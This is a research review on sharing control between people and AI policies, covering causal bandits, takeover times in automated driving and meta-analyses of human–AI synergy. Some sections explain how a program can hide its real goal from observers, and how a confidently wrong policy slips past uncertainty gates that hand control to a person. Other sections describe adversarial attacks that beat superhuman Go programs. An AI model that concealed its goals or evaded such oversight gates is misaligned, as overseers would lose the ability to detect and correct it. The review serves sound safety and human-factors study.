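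Adaptation also complicates training. A copilot needs far more practice than a person can provide, so Schaff and Walter trained theirs with programs that imitated recordings of people flying alone. Real users adjust to the copilot in ways that those recordings don't contain. A copilot may therefore work better or worse with people than in simulation, and how well they do together in the first few minutes may not predict how well they do after an hour.

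## Does sharing control help when cues mislead or an opponent deceives?

When a goal is hidden or a scene is unfamiliar, the person usually has good information that the policy lacks. Deception can remove that advantage. A casino can arrange its machines around people's habits, so that the person makes the mistake instead of the policy. An opponent can hide its goal from all observers, so that the person knows no more than the policy. A misleading input can also fool the policy alone, in which case a person could help, but only if they get control in time. The evidence on these cases comes mostly from mathematics and simulation, with few human participants.

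### A casino that exploits habits

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), describe an imaginary casino with two slot machines. Players are equally likely to be drunk or sober, and the lights are equally likely to be blinking or off. Together these two facts determine which machine a player is inclined to choose, although the players don't realize it. The casino has studied their habits, and its machines detect whether a player is drunk and adjust the odds:

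| Player | Lights | Player's inclination | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

All four rows are equally common, so ordinary customers, who follow their inclination, win 15% of the time. Each machine's win rate averages 30% across the rows, so state inspectors who assign players to machines at random measure a win rate of 30%, which is the legal minimum.

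Ordinary trial-and-error learning does no better than the inspectors' random choices. A standard learning program tries both machines, keeps an average win rate for each, and increasingly plays the one with the higher average. Here both averages settle at 30%, so the program never finds a better machine. Keeping four averages solves this, one for each combination of the machine the player was about to choose and the machine actually played. Players inclined towards machine 1 win 15% of the time on machine 1 and 45% on machine 2, and the figures are reversed for players inclined towards machine 2. A program that is given the player's inclination soon learns to play the other machine, and wins 45% of the time.

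Bareinboim and colleagues simulated runs of 1,000 plays and measured how many fewer wins each program had than if it had always chosen the better machine. The standard program fell about 150 wins short, as a gap of 15 percentage points would predict. A program that also observed the player's inclination fell 11 short. A third program, which started with records of how ordinary customers had done, fell about one short.

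In a second imaginary casino, customers who choose machine 1 win more often than those who choose machine 2 (40% against 15%), but in a randomized trial, players assigned to machine 2 win slightly more often (37.5% against 35%). Neither machine is the better choice for everyone, and going against the player's inclination again wins 45% of the time.

### Why a bad impulse is useful

The player's impulse is informative because the same hidden facts affect both the impulse and the odds. The program does not observe the drunkenness or the lights, but an impulse towards machine 1 rules out two of the table's four rows, and machine 2 has better odds in both of the others. The impulse is therefore useful even though the player chooses badly every time. A program that could observe the drunkenness and the lights directly would win 45% of the time without the player.

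Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, prove a general version of this. If a person's decisions depend only on things the machine also observes, the machine loses nothing by ignoring those decisions. If they also depend on facts that affect the outcome but are hidden from the machine, they may improve the machine's choices, even when the person does worse than chance. Adding the person's decisions as an input can never make the best available policy worse, because the machine could always ignore them.

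Alternating control can't exploit this information. Suppose the policy always plays machine 1. Half the time the player is inclined towards machine 1 too, so the gate has only one command to choose from, and that command wins 15% of the time. The other half of the time they disagree, and the policy's choice wins 45% of the time. A perfect gate would choose the policy's command in every disagreement and still average only 30%, the same as the policy alone. To reach 45%, the system must reject the command when both agree on it.

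The casino example shows why a system might need to know what a person intends to do, but it doesn't support giving that person control. The machine makes the choice using information from the person, which reverses the roles in the usual study of AI advice.

### Limiting how often the machine consults the person

A system that always needs the person's intention saves that person no work. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe hybrid policies, which consult the person only part of the time. At each step, the system first uses the observed state $s$ to decide whether to consult. If it does, it chooses its action from both the state and the person's intended action $x'$:

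$$x \sim \begin{cases} \pi_0(x\mid s) & \text{without consulting}\\ \pi_1(x\mid s,x') & \text{after consulting} \end{cases}$$

The designer sets a limit $\delta$ on the long-run share of steps in which the system consults the person. For example, a car might ask for the driver's input during at most 10% of the expected driving time. The system can't use $x'$ to decide whether to consult, since it doesn't know the person's intention before asking. That restriction makes the best hybrid policy harder to compute, but approximate methods exist.

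Zhang and Bareinboim's earlier paper gives figures for a simulated physician who decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician and the machine both know the patient's steroid level, but only the physician knows the patient's mood and whether the patient is poor. The machine has a complete model of how the treatment works. The physician always picks the worse option for that visit's health score, much like the gamblers. The reward is a health score added up over many visits:

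| Who decides | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 4,649 |
| Random choice | 12,147 |
| Machine alone | 12,162 |
| Machine, consulting up to 10% of the time | 13,023 |
| Machine, consulting up to 50% of the time | 15,580 |
| Machine, consulting up to 90% of the time | 18,736 |
| Machine, always consulting | 19,650 |

The combination beats both the physician and the machine by a wide margin, but the benefit is almost proportional to the amount of consultation. Limiting consultation to 10% achieves about 11% of the gain from constant consultation, and limiting it to 50% achieves about 46%. This is because, in the example's reward table, knowing the physician's intention raises the chance of a good health score by 30 percentage points at either steroid level, so the machine can't gain much by choosing when to consult. If the hidden facts mattered only in certain recognizable states,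 a strict limit would reduce the gain less.

Both papers compare the person alone, the machine alone and the combination. Within the models, the advantage of the combination follows from the mathematics. But the gamblers and the physician are formulas with fixed habits, and no people took part. The method requires interrupting people just before they act to record their final intention. Real gamblers who noticed that the program always did the opposite of what they said might start naming the other slot machine, as people often change how they steer when they have help. The casino could also reverse its odds once enough customers were using the program, which would then have to learn again.

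### Opponents that hide their goals

Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, study programs that travel to a destination while concealing which one it is. Such a program models an observer who assumes that travellers take efficient routes. The observer's probability for each possible goal $g$ is

$$P(g\mid \text{moves}) \propto P(g)\,e^{\Delta_g}, \qquad \Delta_g=\sum_t\Big[Q_g(s_t,a_t)-\max_a Q_g(s_t,a)\Big] .$$

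$P(g)$ is the probability the observer gives goal $g$ before any movement, and $Q_g$ is the value of a move for someone heading to $g$. $\Delta_g$ is 0 if every move so far has been the best one for reaching $g$, and each move that isn't the best lowers it. The program discards moves that make too little progress towards its real goal. Among the rest, it favours those that leave the observer most uncertain, measured by the entropy of the observer's probabilities.

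Suppose a drone could be heading for a hangar or a fuel depot, and an observer considers both equally likely. A direct flight towards the hangar might give $\Delta$ values of 0 for the hangar and −2 for the depot, which raises the probability of the hangar to 88%. A route between the two might give −0.5 for both, which leaves the probabilities at 50%. If the real goal is the hangar, the deceptive program takes the middle route for as long as it can without adding too much to the path cost. In Lewis and Miller's tests, their program reached its real goal at only 1.1 times the cost of the best direct path, compared with 1.6 times for an earlier method trained in the same way.

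No observer, human or machine, can tell which of two goals is real from a move that is equally good for both. Lewis and Miller cite earlier work in which this kind of movement also deceived people. A person can still help through $P(g)$, which represents what an observer knows from other sources. An operator who has heard that the depot is empty might start with a probability of 80% for the hangar. The middle route favours neither goal, so the estimate stays at 80%. Handing control to the person could then help, as it can in other cases where the goal is hidden.

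An opponent can also feint. If the drone first flies straight towards the depot, the same formula gives the depot a probability of 88%, although the real goal is the hangar. An uncertainty gate can call the person when ambiguous movement leaves a goal-inferring policy uncertain, but after a feint the policy is confident about the wrong goal, so the gate may leave it in control. Lewis and Miller's method produces ambiguity, and their experiments compare deceptive programs with one another, not people with policies or teams.

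### Defending an airport against a drone

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023), real people shared control with a learned policy against an opponent. Five friendly drones had to intercept an enemy drone before it reached an airport's restricted zone. The policy steered each friendly drone by turning it one way or the other. It received the drone's position relative to the zone and, when the sensors had found the enemy, relative to the enemy, but no information about the other friendly drones. The human operator had a map of the whole scene and could take over any drone by clicking on a point for it to fly to, so control alternated separately for each drone.

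Eleven people completed the study, most with no drone experience. In one round they controlled all five drones themselves, and in a later round they corrected a trained policy. In the simple scenario the enemy passed through three fixed points, while in the complex one it passed through a single point chosen at random for each game.

| Who controlled the friendly drones | Games won, simple scenario | Games won, complex scenario |
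|---|---|---|
| People alone | 62% | 64% |
| Program with hand-written rules | 60% | 53% |
| Learned policy alone | About 90% | About 80% |
| People correcting the policy | Not reported | Not reported |

Islam and colleagues conclude that collaboration outperforms both people and autonomous drones, but they don't report the win rate of people and the policy together, which is needed to show this. They did train a new policy on 500 winning games in which people had corrected the original one. After 1,000 training games, the new policy won more than 80% of games in the complex scenario, whereas a policy trained from scratch needed 5,000 or more. The paper also reports a 10% improvement in performance over the policy trained from scratch. The new policy flew without human help in these tests, so the results show that human takeovers can provide good training data, but not that people and policies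 sharing control do better than either does alone.

The corrections also made better training data than the same number of winning games by people alone or by a trained policy alone. Islam and colleagues attribute this to variety. People and the policy tended to use different parts of the airspace, and the corrected games covered both.

Participants reported less mental effort, time pressure and frustration when correcting the policy than when flying all five drones, and they rated their own performance higher. Practice may explain part of the difference, because everyone flew the drones manually first. The comparison also can't show whether supervising the policy was worth the effort, because letting it fly alone would have required no effort from them, and it won far more games alone than people did.

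The study included an enemy drone, but the drone did not try to deceive the defenders. The paper describes enemies that use knowledge of the defenders' strategy to plan attacks, whereas the drone in the experiments followed preset points. One point was random, which made the route harder to predict but did not make it a feint. The simulated radar sometimes missed the drone because of ordinary sensor noise. The results therefore can't show whether a person would have noticed a trick that fooled the policy.

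### When the sensors fail

Bad weather can mislead a policy even without an opponent. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human–AI Hybrid Systems*, simulate conditions that impair a human driver, driving software or both. They chose the conditions partly from US records of fatal crashes, many of which happened in fog, rain or darkness. Blocked or broken sensors, such as a camera covered by snow, are another example.

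As in the earlier driving simulation, a learned manager picks the driver and gets its reward at the end of each trip. This manager can switch drivers at any step, but it loses reward for switching too often. Because it learns from collisions, it can learn that a driver tends to crash in certain conditions, even if that driver shows no sign of uncertainty. The trained manager avoided collisions whenever at least one driver could.

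The paper reports that the managed team outperformed either driver alone, which would be synergy. Its largest gains in average reward, up to 127% in one environment and 390% in another, are relative to a manager that picked drivers at random. These gains show that the manager's choices mattered, but they don't measure how far the team beat its better member. The human driver was simulated, and the simulation assumed that both drivers were always alert and ready to take over. Real drivers who were looking elsewhere when the fog came down would probably do worse.

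Fuchs and colleagues also mention deliberate attacks, such as a small sticker that stops a vision system from detecting a stop sign. A manager trained on fog and darkness would be unlikely to switch drivers in response, because the weather would be clear, the sensors would work, and the scene would not resemble the conditions in which the software crashed during training. The manager could learn about stickers only if its training included them.

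### Why a confidently wrong policy keeps control

An uncertainty gate is useful when policies are less certain in the situations where they fail, which is often true of natural failures. To defeat the gate, a deceptive opponent only needs to find an observation that produces the wrong action while keeping the policy's measured uncertainty below the gate's limit.

Suppose a gate measures uncertainty by the variance of five networks' steering commands and gives the driver control when the variance exceeds 10 (the numbers are invented). On a foggy road, the networks propose angles of −9, −3, 2, 6 and 11 degrees. The variance is about 48, so the driver gets control. If someone paints a false lane marking that leads off the road, the networks propose 11.9, 12, 12, 12 and 12.1 degrees, because they all learned from drives in which following lane markings was correct. The variance is only 0.004,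 so the driver doesn't get control and the car follows the false marking. A threshold low enough to catch this would give the driver control on almost every ordinary road.

Other kinds of gate can also fail if they use the same misleading observation. For instance, if a robot reaches for a decoy and the progress model also classifies the decoy as the real object, the gate's estimate of progress rises as the robot gets closer to it. The system needs a source of information that the deception hasn't affected, such as a different kind of sensor or a person with their own view of the scene. That person must also be able to take control without waiting for the gate.

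Confidence can be a poor guide even when nobody is trying to fool the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave questions to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. For each question, a gate picked the person's or the model's answer based on their confidence. The study tested judgments that people made separately, with no steering or handovers, but it did include all three arms (human, model and hybrid).

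The model alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, people alone 49.9%, and the gated combination 69.3%. The combination's gain over the model alone was 0.4 points, or about four of the 952 questions. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect gate could have reached about 78%. The gate missed nearly all of this possible gain because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

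Three of the question sets tested whether people and the model could detect deception by others:

| Question set | Test questions | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |

People did better by one question on the first set and worse on the other two, so a designer can't assume that a person will recognize deception better than the machine. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting difficult questions into smaller ones and giving people the parts on which the model was unsure. This helped with some factual and reading questions but failed on all three deception sets, likely because the smaller questions asked what a conversation was about, not whether someone in it was being deceptive. None of these questions was designed to fool the model itself, so people might have more errors to correct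 if an opponent targeted the model's weaknesses.

### Go programs with a blind spot

The board game Go shows that people can outwit a strong policy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs against KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they played ordinary Go badly. In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones, and the attacker gradually surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically rates its position as winning until shortly before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

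Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without help from a computer. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs that it had not been trained against, which suggests that switching between two similar policies would be a weak defence.

Attempts to fix the underlying weakness have only partly succeeded. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

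Go looks like a promising case for synergy, because the program is much stronger in ordinary positions and a person who knows the trick can recognize the ring. However, these experiments tested programs and people as opponents, and none had them take turns on the same side. A gate that relied on KataGo's estimate of its chances would leave the program in control until the ring was lost. The person would have to watch the whole game, take over while the program's estimate still showed it winning, and then play well enough to keep the lead.

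## Why do human–AI teams fall short of their better member on average?

The Go experiments do not show whether a person and KataGo would play better by taking turns. In studies of many other tasks, human–AI teams do better on average than the person alone but worse than the better member alone. Nearly all of these studies concern advice or joint work rather than alternating control, so the reasons for the shortfall matter more here than its exact size.

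### The averages

Studies measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, speed or error. To combine the results, researchers use Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a 5-point difference is a $g$ of about 0.5.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such differences, called effect sizes, from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Every experiment had human-only, AI-only and team arms. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes an automated update in which AI agents find papers, select those that qualify and extract the numbers. The update covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and shares almost no studies with the original.

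| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (team minus person alone) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (team minus better member) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

Brackets give 95% confidence intervals. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2024 averages would mean the team scored 6.4 points above the person alone and 2.3 points below its better member.

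The update's augmentation figure is based on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Only 171 of those effect sizes have an AI-only arm, which the update did not require, so the others can't be used to test for synergy.

The augmentation figures may be too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over the person alone, which could mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Neither analysis found significant evidence of this for synergy. In the update, removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments weakened the synergy estimate to −0.20, but it remained negative. The automated extraction could also contain errors. A second AI model checked samples of 30 papers, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes.

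The definition of synergy also biases estimates slightly against teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will make one of their measured averages higher, and the team is compared with that one. If each average comes from 50 independent scores, this lowers the synergy estimate by about 0.08. The bias disappears as the gap between the members grows, so it can't explain the large losses when the AI is clearly better.

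### Which member is stronger

In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended heavily on who was better alone. When the person was better, average synergy was +0.46. When the AI was better, it was −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
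|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so in effect the person chose whether to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who detects fake reviews only 55% of the time has little basis for overruling a program that is right 73% of the time.

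A simpler reason for the losses is that the person may start far behind the AI. A person who ignores the AI performs as they would alone, which would match the better member on the bird images but fall 18 points short of it on the hotel reviews. People in the hotel task made up 14 of those 18 points, and the team still did worse than the AI. The starting gap doesn't explain the gain on the bird images, where people must have accepted the AI's answers selectively.

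Under alternating control, how a team compares with its better member depends on who steers by default. On Zhou and colleagues' robot arm, the policy steers unless the person pushes the stick, so a person who never intervenes gets the policy's performance. An inattentive partner therefore does no harm when the policy is strong, and negative synergy comes from needless takeovers. Inattention does hurt performance if the policy is weak. The rule that teams do well when the person is stronger may therefore not hold for systems in which the machine acts by default.

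The update also gives less support to that rule. When the person is the better member, augmentation and synergy are the same comparison, because both measure the team against the person. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams using generative AI beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger. The update therefore does not clearly reproduce the synergy that the 2024 analysis found when the person was stronger.

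A person's skill can also change during a project. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested AI assistance for fact-checking. The raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained practice, and the form of assistance that had worked best earlier then gave no significant benefit.

The type of task also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the members' relative strength. In the 2024 analysis, average synergy was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. The second figure was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two was significant. In the update, the AI outperformed people mainly on tasks with fixed options, and the two performed about equally at creating things. Steering a robot fits neither category well, because each choice changes the options that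 follow.

### Dividing the work

In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person had to reconcile them. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that teams might have done better if the AI had handled only the parts it was clearly better at. The person would then not have to judge whose answer was right in each case. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't show whether dividing the work this way helps.

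The update found that division of labour was associated with higher augmentation ($p=0.005$) and higher synergy ($p=0.031$). This evidence is suggestive at best, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in other ways. Synergy can also be higher but still negative, meaning that the team performs worse than its better member.

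Alternating control divides the work over time, so the finding is encouraging for tasks with recognizable stages. If the person always reaches for the cup and the policy always grasps it, the gate only needs to detect the end of the reach. A fixed division helps much less when the policy's failures are scattered through every stage. The gate then has to predict each failure, just as people have to judge when advice is wrong.

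### Could people learn to use the AI better?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 papers and found that the typical experiment had one session, a median of 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after they decide.

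Average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although either figure could be zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers:

| AI explained its answers | Synergy | 95% credible interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Without outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. An explanation can make a wrong answer look convincing, and someone who never learns the right answer can't find out that it was wrong.

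The evidence for the negative figure is much better than the evidence for the positive one. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the supplement by Berger and colleagues lists only four feedback studies that used explanations. More importantly, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding each of the other study characteristics from 2024 in turn, and the direction of the results held, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences.

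Experiments outside the 74 studies have varied feedback directly, with mixed results. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. Participants first made predictions alone, then revised them after seeing an AI's prediction. The experimenters randomly assigned them to get explanations, feedback, both or neither. The AI's predictions were the same in every condition, so any improvement in accuracy would also have raised synergy.

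Feedback significantly improved accuracy in only one of the two experiments. Explanations did not improve it in either, and combining them with feedback gave no detectable extra benefit. These results count against the pattern in the reanalysis, although ten scored predictions per person may be too few for people to learn much. Feedback also made people's revisions more extreme. The share that went beyond the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%.

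Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a much clearer effect in conversations about science, logic and probability questions. With feedback, people followed an assistant that was always right 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not distinguish between the two assistants. The study measured reliance on advice, not synergy, and the assistants differed in accuracy as much as possible. It is harder to learn when to trust an AI that is right in some situations and wrong in others.

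People who share control of a machine often see the result immediately, such as a cup falling, but they see the result of only one party's command. Someone who takes over from a policy never finds out whether it would have recovered by itself, whereas a participant in an advice study with feedback can compare both their own answer and the advice with the truth. Repeated takeovers may therefore teach people less about the policy than the same number of advice trials.

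### Slowing the AI to human pace

A team can also fall short because its members are badly coordinated. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested this with *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players make and deliver onion soup in a shared kitchen. Both players act at once, each with their own character, so this is joint work rather than alternating control.

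The experiment compared pairs of people, pairs of AIs and mixed pairs over 20 rounds. In the first study, the AI could act in every frame of the game. In the second, the same learned policy paused between actions, with the length of each pause drawn from recordings of human players. The final samples included 62 human pairs, 91 people who played with the fast AI and 85 who played with the slow one.

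Roessling and colleagues divided the mixed pairs' average number of deliveries by that of the better same-kind pair, so a score above 1 would mean that mixing people and AI beat both alternatives:

| AI speed | Mixed pairs' score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One action per frame | 0.13 | Mixed pairs did worse than both human pairs and AI pairs |
| Human pace | 0.75 | Mixed pairs still did worse than both, by a smaller margin |

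The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 exaggerates the improvement in teamwork. Slowing the AI also removed the AI pairs' advantage over the human pairs, so the human–AI pairs had a lower standard to meet. At human pace, AI pairs and human pairs performed about equally well, but human–AI pairs delivered about a quarter fewer soups. The shortfall therefore can't come simply from one member being weaker.

A clearer division of labour did emerge in the mixed pairs. With the fast AI, people did more than the AI at every job. The slow AI contributed more to putting onions in the pot, while people contributed more to plating and delivery. The mixed pairs still had negative synergy, so clear roles are not enough when the partners don't fit together well.

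One likely reason is that the policy was trained only with a copy of itself acting at the same speed, so working with a human put it in situations its training had not covered. Roessling and colleagues suggest training future policies with partners that act at many speeds. The same problem can arise in alternating control when a person leaves the robot in a position unfamiliar to the policy that takes over. Matching the pace would not solve the problem in that case.

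Adding an AI can also make human teams worse at physical tasks. In a virtual-reality task that combined perception and movement, Qin (2025) found that teams with an AI did worse than all-human teams, especially when the task was difficult. People in the mixed teams communicated less and were less engaged, even as their opinion of the AI improved.

### How far the averages apply to taking turns

The Berger and colleagues supplement also records how the person and the AI interacted in each of the 370 comparisons from 2024:

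| Arrangement | Effect sizes |
|---|---|
| Person decided while seeing the AI's output | 236 |
| Person decided first, then could revise | 114 |
| Person could ask for the AI's output | 8 |
| AI's output appeared after a delay | 8 |
| AI offered advice when it judged this necessary | 4 |

Only two of the 370 involved a system that carried out its own choice unless the person vetoed it. Every experiment took place in a laboratory or online, and none gave participants a second task to do at the same time. The average therefore contains almost no information about people who must notice a machine's mistake while it is acting, and none about people who are also busy with something else.

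The pooled data also don't show what happens over a sequence of decisions. They are average scores across all trials, and most trials were separate cases, where one partner's mistakes couldn't make the other's next decision harder. Under alternating control they can, which could make synergy lower than in advice studies. But a gate that doesn't depend on the person's judgment could avoid some of the mistakes people make when choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

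Even for advice, the average is a poor guide to any particular system. For synergy, an estimated 97.7% of the variation between results in the 2024 analysis, and 93.8% in the update, came from real differences rather than sampling error ($I^2$). The characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of this variation.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an exception involving repeated decisions. A standard planning algorithm supplied recommendations to a person, to a language model, or to a language model whose output then went to a person. The last arrangement averaged 0.534, about 10% higher than the better of the other two, which averaged 0.484. This is strong evidence of synergy in that task, but the person still received advice, and the human-only arm also had the algorithm's help.

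The synergy that Reddy and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues found in shared control is also consistent with the negative average. Their tasks favoured a team because the person and the machine tended to fail for different reasons. A few such studies can't show how often a team that alternates control beats its better member across the full range of tasks.

The closest pooled evidence comes from adaptive automation, in which the division of work between a person and a machine changes during a task. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of industrial and similar tasks, including supervision of several drones. Compared with manual control or a fixed level of automation, adaptive automation improved task performance by a $g$ of about 0.35, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.60, and reduced workload by about 0.50. Benefits were largest when switches were based on the operator's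 condition and smallest when they were triggered by poor performance.

These figures deserve less weight than the other averages. The paper gives only approximate results, and some of the systems changed the amount of assistance without handing over control completely. It also mixes comparisons against manual control with comparisons against fixed automation, and it does not compare switching with whichever of the person or the machine performs better alone.

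## What goes wrong at the moment of handover?

The best measurements of how much a handover harms performance come from research on automated cars. In a typical study, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, until a signal prompts the participant to take over. The researchers then record what happens. Participants in these studies actually take control rather than just receive advice, but nearly all of the evidence concerns driving and covers only takeovers, not the return of control to the machine.

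### The steps of a takeover

A person taking over has to notice the request, work out what is happening, choose an action, carry it out, and steady the vehicle. These steps overlap, so a driver can have their hands on the wheel before they know why they need to take over.

*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* groups the steps into three periods and compares their sum with the time available:

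$$T_{\text{react}}+T_{\text{resume}}+T_{\text{stabilize}} \;\le\; \frac{d_{\text{hazard}}-d_{\text{safe}}}{v} .$$

Here $d_{\text{hazard}}$ is the distance to the hazard, $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car must keep from it, and $v$ is the car's speed. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead and must stay 20 metres clear of it. That leaves 6 seconds for the handover. If the driver needs 1 second to react, 2 to resume control and 4 to stabilize the car, the handover takes 7 seconds and fails, even though the driver is steering after 3.

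Researchers call the time available for a takeover the time budget. Takeover time usually means the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), puts that input at about 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake travel. Takeover time therefore excludes the time the driver then takes to stabilize the vehicle, and a short takeover time doesn't prove that the driver understood the situation.

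### Out of the loop

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A driver might see a row of cones, realize that the lane is closing, and expect the lorry alongside to hold its position. A driver who has been watching a film has to rebuild all three in seconds at handover.

People who have left a task to automation are often slow to notice a failure or unable to respond to it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, made some or all of the decisions and then failed. The experiment varied how much control operators kept. Operators with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions by themselves, and those who had kept more control lost less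 awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The task required navigation decisions but no steering, so it measured only the mental part of a takeover.

The problem also appears outside the laboratory. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reports that after the Patriot missile system fired on friendly aircraft, a US Army investigation acknowledged that the system's operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking.

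For alternating control, this creates a conflict between calling the person rarely and keeping them able to take over well. The worked example with the imperfect gate assumed that the person performs as well after taking over as when steering throughout. If being out of the loop lowers the person's success rate by 20 percentage points in both ordinary and ambiguous situations, the team's score falls from 88.4% to 83.6%, slightly below the 84% the policy scores alone.

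### How soon drivers touch the controls

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what causes the differences, they compared conditions within the same studies:

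| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the takeover* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
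| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

Rows with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies. The first row shows that drivers who are given more time take longer to take over. Takeover time therefore depends on when drivers choose to act as well as how quickly they can, and a slow takeover may mean the driver is being careful. The longest average, almost 20 seconds, came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

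These averages don't show the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions with longer averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The people in those cars were probably test drivers watching the road, so we can infer little from their times about how quickly someone reading a magazine would take over.

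### How long drivers take to drive well

*Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 15 people took over a simulated car and steered around an obstacle while researchers recorded their eye movements, arm-muscle activity and steering. Drivers hardly steered during the first second. From about 2 to 6 seconds they oversteered and corrected themselves, and their steering settled after about 6 seconds. Their arm muscles tensed all at once at first and later worked in a coordinated pattern. These timings are approximate because they come from a small group performing one emergency manoeuvre.

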